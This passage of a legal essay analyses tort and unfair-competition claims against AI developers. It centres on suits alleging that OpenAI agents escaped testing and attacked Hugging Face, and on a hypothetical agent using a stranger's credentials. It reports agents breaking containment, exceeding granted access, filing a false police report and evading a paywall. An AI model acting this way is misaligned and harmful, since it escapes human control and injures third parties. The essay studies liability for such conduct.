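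OpenAI has long warned about cyberattacks, which raises the familiar problem of how to describe the risk. For example, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which OpenAI researchers helped write, was mainly about people using AI to attack others. An agent attacking someone without instructions is a different danger, although a company that knows its model is good at hacking has an obvious reason to contain it.

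The complaint's opening paragraphs base this case entirely on OpenAI's own knowledge, statements and conduct. They mention neither the theory of instrumental convergence nor the experiments on shutdown and resources. Their closest reference is a quotation from current and former OpenAI employees, who warned of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress would lead to a catastrophic loss of control. This approach is sensible because OpenAI's agents had already escaped, so the state has less need of outside papers. A plaintiff suing a developer with no record of such incidents would need the research much more.

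#### How much foreseeability matters to the state's claims

Bonta is suing under the Unfair Competition Law rather than bringing an ordinary negligence claim for damages, so the state could win without a ruling that the attack was foreseeable in the sense that matters to the patient's case. A business practice breaks that law if it is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and it counts as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. If OpenAI falsely told people that it constantly oversaw its tests, the state could succeed on this claim even if nobody could have foreseen the attack. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports a similar allegation, that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous monitoring its own safety framework called for.

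Public nuisance may require more than foreseeability. It covers an unreasonable interference with the rights or safety of a community or a considerable number of people. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), California cities and counties sued companies that had decades earlier promoted lead paint for use inside homes. The appeal court required proof that the companies actually knew of the danger at the time, not just that they should have known, but it accepted circumstantial evidence of that knowledge. For instance, Sherwin-Williams had published an article in 1900 describing white lead as a deadly poison.

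If courts apply the same rule to OpenAI, the state will need to prove actual knowledge, which may be why it alleges that the company acted "knowingly". Safety research that OpenAI's staff had read or written could then help prove it. The system card for o1, in which OpenAI described the model's behavior as power seeking, would be more useful than any outside paper. OpenAI could answer that it knew of a general risk but believed its test environment would contain it.

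The state also has to deal with the attack being over, because an order to end a nuisance or an injunction against a practice makes most sense if the danger continues. This helps explain why the state emphasizes the other incidents and alleges that any product connected to the internet could be at risk. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had improved safety since the summer, which is a good argument against an injunction but not against penalties.

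The state wants OpenAI to give up profits and each defendant to pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far larger if each misleading statement counted as a violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about surgical mesh, a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 deceptive communications.

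OpenAI replied publicly that the suit appears to single it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". This reply could hurt OpenAI on foreseeability, because it can hardly claim that a problem was unknown if every major lab had identified it. The reply is more useful on breach, where OpenAI could argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, though common practice is not a complete defense.

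The dispute over documents also shows how hard it can be to establish what a developer knew. Bonta's office had opened a formal investigation by August and served a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI sent little more than public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). If that is true, an attorney general with subpoena powers struggled to obtain records that an injured patient would also need.

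A victory for the state could help later plaintiffs. California courts can stop a defendant from relitigating an issue, even against a new opponent, if the parties to an earlier case actually litigated the same issue and the court had to decide it to reach judgment. A finding that OpenAI knew its agents could break out of their test environment might qualify. Neither a ruling based only on misleading statements nor a settlement without admissions would establish whether OpenAI knew this.

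### The suits by nonprofits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law nonprofit, sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September, seven weeks before Bonta did. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST argues that OpenAI "straightforwardly violated California law" by failing to rein in hundreds of agents it knew were out of control. LASST treats the intrusion as a computer crime and is seeking an injunction.

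California's main computer-crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code, covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses, or "causes to be accessed," a computer. The second phrase suits AI agents because a company can cause access without any employee doing it directly. The knowledge requirement is harder to meet, because a developer that should have foreseen an intrusion may be negligent without having knowingly caused it. LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew what its agents were doing is therefore essential to a section 502 claim, whereas it would only strengthen a negligence claim.

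In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of the Morris worm's creator because he had intended the worm to enter other people's computers, even though he had not intended the damage. LASST could use this to argue that OpenAI can be liable without having intended any harm. OpenAI, which told its agents to break into practice targets, would reply that it never intended them to enter Hugging Face's computers.

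Standing, the right to bring the claim, is another obstacle. Section 502 lets the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data sue, and the most obvious plaintiff is Hugging Face. Other organizations usually rely on the Unfair Competition Law, which treats violations of other laws as unfair competition. Since 2004, however, a private plaintiff under that law must have lost money or property because of the unfair competition.

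In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to countering the practice, as long as it did not spend that time on the lawsuit. LASST would probably need to show something similar. A private plaintiff can obtain an injunction or the return of its own money under this law, but not damages, so the suit would not compensate anyone the attack hurt.

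On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits brought a much broader suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Their counsel include a LASST lawyer. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. In one, an Anthropic model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. In another, an agent got around a paywall to reach vote-count data from the state of Georgia. The nonprofits want the court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models.

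These plaintiffs rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. They quote Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, predicting in 2015 that AI would most likely "lead to the end of the world", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimating a 25 percent chance that things will go very badly. They also cite safety research by a defendant, a Google DeepMind paper on severe harms from highly capable AI.

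The nonprofits use the black-box argument against the developers. They allege that the companies do not fully understand their systems, know this, and therefore cannot protect the public. This may be a reasonable argument for an injunction against future danger, but it would do little to prove that the patient's injury was foreseeable. The incidents the nonprofits list are much better evidence of foreseeability than the predictions of catastrophe.

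| Suit | Main legal theory | What the defendant must have known or foreseen | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California v. OpenAI | Public nuisance | Probably actual knowledge of the danger | Order to end the danger |
| California v. OpenAI | Unfair competition: misleading the public | Nothing, if the statements were likely to deceive | Injunction, penalties, loss of profits |
| LASST v. OpenAI | Computer crime | Knowing access, or knowingly causing it | Injunction |
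| Public Citizen and others v. five AI developers | Unfair competition | Depends on whether the practice is unlawful or unfair; the plaintiffs allege knowledge | Injunction |
| The patient's claim | Negligence | What a reasonable developer would have foreseen | Damages |

### Duty and foreseeability in the chatbot cases

Most negligence claims for damages against AI developers have come from people harmed after conversations with chatbots. These cases concern what a chatbot said rather than an agent breaking into a computer, but they have produced the first arguments over what an AI developer must foresee.

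In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued for negligence and product liability. As Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable* explains, they also sought an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, including mandatory age verification. The case shows that a plaintiff can seek both damages and an order to change the product. In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed, among other things, the boy's "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. Section 1714.46 would not forbid that argument, because the argument blames the user and not the AI. But a developer could not use it against the patient in the clinic case, who never used the agent.

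Other plaintiffs have tried to prove foreseeability from OpenAI's internal decisions and warnings. In Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Allan Brooks alleges that his mental health crisis was the foreseeable result of a decision to cut back safety testing and rush ChatGPT to market. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), Lines, who survived a suicide attempt, alleges that OpenAI knew of the danger because its safety staff had warned about it.

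If Lines can prove the staff warnings, they are better evidence than the missing tests, because Brooks would still need an expert to explain what those tests would have found.

Florida's attorney general sued over ChatGPT in June 2026 on ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and asked for damages as well as penalties (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). California chose a narrower set of claims in the agent case, which is understandable because negligence law gives little protection against losses like Hugging Face's, and a nuisance or unfair competition claim avoids that problem.

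*Doe v. OpenAI*, described by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), is the complaint most relevant to the patient. A woman alleges that a ChatGPT user harassed and threatened her and that OpenAI failed to intervene. She bases one claim on negligent entrustment, the rule that can make someone liable for lending a car to a person they know is drunk. She argues that OpenAI owed a duty to her and "other foreseeable victims" in deciding whom to trust with its product. Like the patient, she was hurt by someone else's use of the developer's system. But her alleged harasser was one identifiable user whose account OpenAI could have closed. The patient would instead have to argue that the developer was careless in trusting the agent itself, which no existing entrustment rule clearly covers.

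*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) went further than any of these complaints, because a judge ruled on whether the claims could proceed. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims, including negligence. Under Florida law, a defendant owes a duty if its conduct creates a general and foreseeable zone of risk, so at that stage Garcia did not have to show that the company could have predicted exactly what happened to her son. This standard is close to the categorical approach Abungu recommends for agents.

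The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so the ruling contains no finding about what the company knew. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury considered breach or proximate cause. A patient suing in Florida could still cite the decision to get past a motion to dismiss. The developer would point out that a company offering a conversational chatbot knows someone will read its output, whereas a developer whose agent clears computing backlogs has no similar reason to think about patients.

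The other ruling in these cases, from April 2026, was procedural. A federal judge in California let the estate of a man who had killed his mother and himself continue its suit against OpenAI while his mother's estate sued in state court. The judge saw "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). The mother's estate may eventually set a more useful precedent, because it will have to establish what duty OpenAI owed to someone killed by one of its users.

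## How safety research could raise the standard of care

To prove negligence, a patient must show that the developer should have expected its agent to take other people's server capacity, and must also name a reasonable precaution that the developer left out and that would have prevented the injury. Foreseeability alone is not enough, since every driver can foresee an accident and driving is not careless for that reason. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) predicts that people harmed by AI systems will find it extremely difficult to identify such a precaution. Safety research can help them, because researchers who measure a dangerous behavior often also test ways to reduce it.

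### The Hand formula

The best-known way of weighing a precaution comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a New York pier with five other barges tied outside it. After men from a tug adjusted the *Anna C*'s mooring lines, all six barges broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*. Two tugs came to help, and their pumps could have kept the barge afloat. But its attendant had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody knew it was leaking, and it sank.

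In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), the appeals judge Learned Hand made a barge owner's duty depend on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. Hand thought it fair to require somebody aboard during working hours in a crowded wartime harbor.

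The owner lost compensation only for the sinking. The owner still recovered in full for the propeller damage, because a bargee could not have kept the barges from breaking loose. A court could divide the losses in the clinic case the same way if the only missing precaution was a stop control that the agent could not block, because that control would not have saved the overwritten files.

Some invented figures illustrate the formula. Suppose customers run the agent 10 million times a year, and one run in 10,000 leaves it short of capacity with no permitted way to finish. The developer estimates that the agent takes someone else's capacity in 5 percent of those runs, that one such incident in 1,000 seriously injures somebody, and that each injury costs $10 million. A system that lets the agent use only the credentials issued for its task would prevent all of these incidents and cost $2 million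 a year.

| Invented figures, per year | Before any study | Study finds more misbehavior | Study finds a cheaper safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with no permitted way to finish | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share in which the agent takes outside capacity | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| Incidents | 50 | 300 | 50 |
| Expected serious injuries (P) | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Expected loss (P × L) | $500,000 | $3 million | $500,000 |
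| Cost of the safeguard (B) | $2 million | $2 million | $300,000 |
| Is it careless to leave it out? | No | Yes | Yes |

Either kind of study can therefore make a previously reasonable decision careless. If the cheaper safeguard prevented only 70 percent of incidents, it would still avoid $350,000 of expected loss for $300,000. The result also depends on which losses the court includes. Adding $40,000 of damaged files per incident would raise the expected loss in the first column to $2.5 million and make it careless to leave out the safeguard even without new research.

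A developer can also be careless in deciding not to test. Suppose it has run no tests and estimates a four-in-five chance that the true rate is 5 percent and a one-in-five chance that it is 30 percent. Its expected loss is then $1 million, too little to justify the $2 million safeguard. But if a test revealed the higher rate, buying the safeguard would save $1 million more than it cost. A one-in-five chance of saving $1 million is worth $200,000, so it would be careless to skip a test that cost $50,000.

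No real court will have figures this precise. The share of incidents that injure somebody is a guess, since no known incident of this kind has injured anyone. Jurors do not normally do the arithmetic anyway. California's standard instruction, quoted by the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), tells them to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. English judges weigh the same considerations without a formula, as they did in *Bolton*. The patient would probably gain more from a study that identifies a cheap safeguard than from one that refines the probability estimate, because an engineer can testify about what a software change costs.

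### How a finding becomes a standard

Jurors would learn about a published finding mainly from expert witnesses, who would explain that a safeguard existed, how well it worked and whether the developer could have used it. Ramakrishnan expects plaintiffs to have trouble finding such experts. Former employees of the large laboratories founded many of the leading outside testing groups, and some may still own shares in their former employers. The groups also depend on the laboratories for access to the laboratories' models. Academics have their own reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

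Industry custom is the other common evidence of what reasonable care requires. It is persuasive for either side but not conclusive, as a case about two tugboats shows. In 1928, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale blew up off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. A station at Arlington had broadcast weather forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter, but neither tug had a working radio receiver. The sets on board belonged to the masters personally, and only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios.

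In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) held the tugs' owner liable for not providing radios. He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Some operators already had radios, so he readily called the others "too slack". It also mattered that a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and that the lack of one had made a difference. The master of the *Montrose* said he would certainly have turned in to shelter if he had heard the evening forecast.

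A developer that lets its agents use any credential they find could therefore be careless even if most competitors do the same. The patient would need evidence like the master's testimony, perhaps from running the same model again with the safeguard in place. In one 2026 experiment, policy reminders and a reporting channel reduced rule-breaking. These safeguards were probably as cheap as a radio, but the samples were too small to prove that they were as reliable.

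A competitor's better test results are not enough by themselves, since the patient must identify what the competitor did differently. Ramakrishnan suggests a statute that would go further than *The T.J. Hooper*. A developer that negligently caused a catastrophe would face extra damages or penalties if it had omitted a specific precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the harm. Its directors could be personally liable. The patient could not use such a law, because a single injury is not a catastrophe, but the law would give every developer a reason to study what its competitors were doing.

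A safety practice can help establish the standard of care before it becomes universal. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), reproduced by Open Casebook, a tenant had won $240,000 after an accident with a bathtub enclosure made of ordinary glass. New York's highest court agreed that jurors could find the landlord negligent using evidence that shatterproof glass was becoming standard. But it ordered a new trial because the jury had also heard about a glass-safety statute that did not apply to the older enclosure.

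*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary technical standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, can already carry legal weight because courts look for reasonable practice and not merely common practice. That is right in principle, but a plaintiff would struggle to prove that a developer fell short of this framework because it leaves open what developers should do. Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) cites the criticism that much of the framework is "underdetermined" and that it is not even a checklist.

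Fathom, an AI governance organization, objects to leaving the standard to juries. Jurors are not experts, and they may have to decide what was reasonable ten years earlier in a "very messy and very nascent field". By then, Fathom argues, companies will learn almost nothing useful from the verdict. This objection is stronger for disputes over advanced training methods than for the clinic case, because a juror in 2036 could still understand why an agent should not have been able to use a stranger's credential.

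### Safety frameworks, statutes and accords

Written rules can make a jury's job easier. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Failure to follow industry standards is also strong evidence. Compliance helps a defendant but does not guarantee a win, unless the legislature has provided otherwise.

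| Document | Does it name loss of control? | Main requirements | Effect of a breach on the patient's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety frameworks | Anthropic's and Google's have covered it | Whatever the company has promised | Some evidence of carelessness |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Publish a framework, follow it, report serious incidents | Some evidence; probably no presumption of negligence |
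| New York's RAISE Act | Indirectly, through crimes a model commits by itself | Safety protocols and incident reports | Little, and none before 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Yes, as one of four main risks | Assess and reduce the risk before release | Evidence of good practice |
| White House Accord | Not in the measures announced by early December 2026 | Safety teams, outside auditors, minimum controls | Little until the standards exist |

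A company's own safety framework is the least certain of these. Jurors can often hear that a company broke its own rules, but breaking them does not automatically make it negligent, because that would punish companies for setting high standards. New York's highest court ruled in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005) that breaking an internal rule is not even evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. An AI developer could rely on *Gilson* only by arguing that its promises about controlling its models went beyond what reasonable care required, an argument a jury might not like.

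SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. It also includes a model acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The frameworks must also address models that get around oversight during the company's internal use, which applies to the version of the clinic case in which the agent escapes from a test.

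California's Evidence Code presumes negligence when a defendant's violation of a statute injures someone the statute was designed to protect, and the injury is of the kind it was designed to prevent. The patient would struggle to use this presumption, because SB 53 is about catastrophes far larger than a single injury. But if the developer promised in its framework to restrict its agents' credentials and did not, the patient could use the promise to show that the precaution was feasible.

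New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on changes to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Ramakrishnan quotes its definition of critical harm, which covers a model that acts with "no meaningful human intervention" and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. An agent that knowingly used a stranger's credential might fit that description, but the Act also sets a threshold for mass harm. Under *Trimarco*, a New York judge might not let the jury hear about a statute that was not meant to protect this patient.

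The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most explicit about the behavior. It lists power-seeking among the possible sources of loss of control, which it treats as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Developers that sign the code agree to assess this risk for their most capable models and to decide in advance how much of it is acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which regulators enforce, so breaking the code does not by itself give an injured person a claim.

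An American or English court could still treat the code as evidence of what leading developers considered reasonable. In the EU, the patient might have a stronger claim under the new product liability directive, which lets courts presume a defect when a product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage that occurred. It is unsettled whether the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models count as such requirements.

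Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If those standards require companies to limit what their agents can access, a company that signed and did nothing would struggle to defend itself. A clear standard would also help companies that followed it, as the noise code helped the employers in *Baker*. Standards that only call for good governance will not help either side in a lawsuit much.

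Ramakrishnan argues that developers should not be able to deny in court that they have a duty to guard against dangerous models, because they voluntarily promised the US government in 2023 that they would do so. The government may have held back from regulating them partly because of that promise. The same argument would apply to the Accord. Its weakness, which Ramakrishnan acknowledges, is that the injured person usually never relied on the promise or even knew about it.

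### When research finds no remedy

Some research makes it harder for a plaintiff to prove breach. A study that documents a danger and finds no reliable way to prevent it proves foreseeability, but it also helps the developer argue that it took reasonable care. If the plaintiff claims only that the developer should have trained an agent that never exceeds its authority, the developer's expert can cite the study to show that nobody knew how to do that.

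Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), thinks a company that does all the standard training and testing is unlikely to be liable, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail. Courts consider only a narrow range of precautions. If someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court considers whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or should have made the trip. Weil likewise expects courts not to consider whether a company should have built or released an AI system at all.

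The patient can avoid much of this difficulty, as with factual cause, by basing the claim on the agent's access instead of its training. That claim is harder to make when an agent manages a company's entire computer network, because the agent needs broad access to do its job. A plaintiff injured by that kind of agent might have no precaution to propose except keeping it off the market or limiting its work.

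Ramakrishnan argues that courts can treat the release of an AI system as careless in itself. Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton*, Lord Reid remarked that nobody should play cricket on a ground where the game cannot be played without creating a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan accepts that judges do not let juries decide whether some activities should have been undertaken at all, such as a truck driver taking a longer route for the scenery, but argues that society does not extend its tolerance of ordinary driving to the release of an AI system that may do serious harm nobody knows how to prevent.

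Ramakrishnan also looked for cases in which an AI developer argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers instead said that they had taken reasonable precautions. This suggests that their lawyers do not expect Weil's narrow view of breach to protect them, perhaps because a jury might respond by awarding punitive damages.

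The two positions differ less in practice than they seem to. *Lance* concerned a drug with no acceptable use, and the cricket club in *Bolton* won. A general-purpose agent has many good uses, so a claim that the developer should have withdrawn it will usually fail. A claim that the developer should have delayed the release by a few weeks, or given the agent less access at first, is much more plausible. In the invented example, suppose no technical safeguard exists and the agent misbehaves at the higher rate, for an expected loss of $3 million. If withdrawing the agent would cost its users and developer $50 million, continuing to supply it is reasonable, but it is careless not to require a person's approval before the agent uses any outside server if that would cost $1 million and prevent nearly all the harm.

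The developer would answer that restricting an agent makes it a worse product and would send customers to a competitor. That cost is real, but courts need not simply accept the argument, because under *The T.J. Hooper* an industry cannot justify low standards by pointing to its own customs.

### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

Courts could also treat an AI agent's behavior as evidence of carelessness when the injured person can't identify a precaution the developer should have taken. The ALI Adviser, a website of the American Law Institute, summarizes Ramakrishnan's proposal for a malfunction doctrine in negligence. Under this proposal, if an AI system injures someone by doing what would be a crime or a deliberate civil wrong for a person, the injured person could get to a jury without further evidence of breach. The jury could then find for either side. In a stronger version,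 the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

The idea extends *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), a rule under which a jury may infer negligence from an accident of a kind that negligence usually causes. Many states already have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction. In the clinic case, the patient would show that the agent had knowingly used someone else's credential, which could be a computer crime if a person did it. The patient would not need an expert to explain what the developer should have done, though foreseeability and causation would still be in dispute.

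Ramakrishnan reasons that a serious malfunction suggests the developer either failed to look for the problem or found it and released the model anyway. This inference is convincing if careful developers rarely produce agents that behave this way. If safety tests show that even the best agents occasionally take access they should not have, a single incident is much weaker evidence of carelessness, and the developer could use published misbehavior rates to rebut the inference.

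Some scholars prefer to make plaintiffs prove fault in detail because the plaintiffs' lawyers then uncover and publicize what companies did. Ramakrishnan answers that it is unfair to make an injured person pay to inform the public. In any case, plaintiffs in the early chatbot suits already make detailed allegations about rushed testing, since proof of bad conduct can increase what a jury awards.

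Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care to some purely financial losses. For example, a model might repeatedly enter a company's database without damaging anything, but force the company to spend heavily on an investigation. The company could not recover that money under ordinary negligence law. If courts defined the wrong as computer-crime law does, the server company in the clinic case might recover its lost revenue. The clinic would have a weaker argument because the agent never entered the clinic's own systems.

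### Strict liability and punitive damages

Negligence may be the wrong test if agents remain dangerous even when everyone is careful. Hawthorne raises this possibility in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) for companies whose agents might harm third parties. American law already has an alternative, strict liability, for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite. Under section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Whoever carries on the activity is liable for the kind of harm that makes it dangerous, even if they were not negligent.

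Weil wants courts to apply this rule to training and deploying advanced AI systems that people cannot predict or control. Research that finds no fix would then help plaintiffs by showing that the danger remains despite reasonable care. Section 20 would still require the danger to be foreseeable.

The patient would face several obstacles under the present rule:

- Clearing computing jobs does not obviously create a *highly significant* risk of physical harm, even if it occasionally leads to some.
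- AI agents are becoming common, and section 20 excludes activities in common use. Weil could reply that very few companies train the most advanced models.
- Courts rarely apply the rule to a company that has sold a dangerous object to someone else. This would not protect a developer whose agent escaped from an internal test, and it may not protect one that runs the agent on its own servers.

Ramakrishnan also opposes strict liability in principle, because it makes a developer pay for all the harm its models cause while the developer receives only part of the benefit they bring to society. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about medicine doses might train its model to refuse too many sensible questions. Weil would address this by having the government subsidize beneficial AI, but Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would leave the developer with the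 same reason to refuse those questions. The objection is much weaker in the clinic case, because society loses little when agents are discouraged from taking capacity from strangers.

The possibility of bankruptcy can weaken a developer's incentive to spend on safety under strict liability. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth $5 billion might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. Raising its safety spending from $50 million to $200 million would cut the chance of disaster from 0.5 percent to 0.1 percent, preventing $800 million of expected harm. But the company can lose only the $5 billion it has, so under strict liability the extra $150 million would save it just $20 million on average, and it would have no financial reason to spend the money. Under negligence, the same spending might convince a jury that the company had been careful, which would save the company.

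A Rhode Island bill, S0358, would set a rule between the two. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* says the bill would make developers liable for injuries to people who were not using the AI, if the AI's conduct would have been negligent or intentional for a human. This would protect someone like the patient. The bill was still before a state senate committee when the article was written.

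To address the bankruptcy problem, Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. If an AI system causes a modest injury that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the injury and also for the larger risk it had taken. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and there are 1,000 smaller incidents for every one. Charging $1 billion for each incident would make developers pay for the whole risk in advance. With only ten incidents per catastrophe, the charge would be $100 billion each, which few companies could pay. Weil accepts that the proposal works poorly if such incidents are rare.

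Under existing law, punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on injuries that never happened. The US Supreme Court has also set constitutional limits. It said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid, and in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that juries may not use them to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. An award many times larger than the plaintiff's losses, for a catastrophe that never happened, would be hard to reconcile with either decision. Legislation could change the requirement of malice or recklessness but not the constitutional limits.

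The proposal might also encourage the wrong kind of safety work. In a discussion below *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that developers might learn to prevent the small, embarrassing incidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk behind them. To avoid this, Weil would base the award heavily on how much preventing the small harm would also have reduced the risk of the large one. In the clinic case, a court would have to estimate how much the chance of a disaster falls with better control over a stray credential. Weil has asked safety researchers to work on such estimates.

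These limits are part of a wider disagreement about whether lawsuits should be the main way to control AI risk. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that they should, because liability directly addresses the harm developers impose on others. Van der Merwe and colleagues give lawsuits a supporting role. Ramakrishnan, who argued in 2024 that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, now thinks the government urgently needs to require safety work before anyone gets hurt. If such requirements covered ordinary injuries as well as catastrophes, they would also help the patient in court by spelling out the precautions that a plaintiff now has to identify alone.
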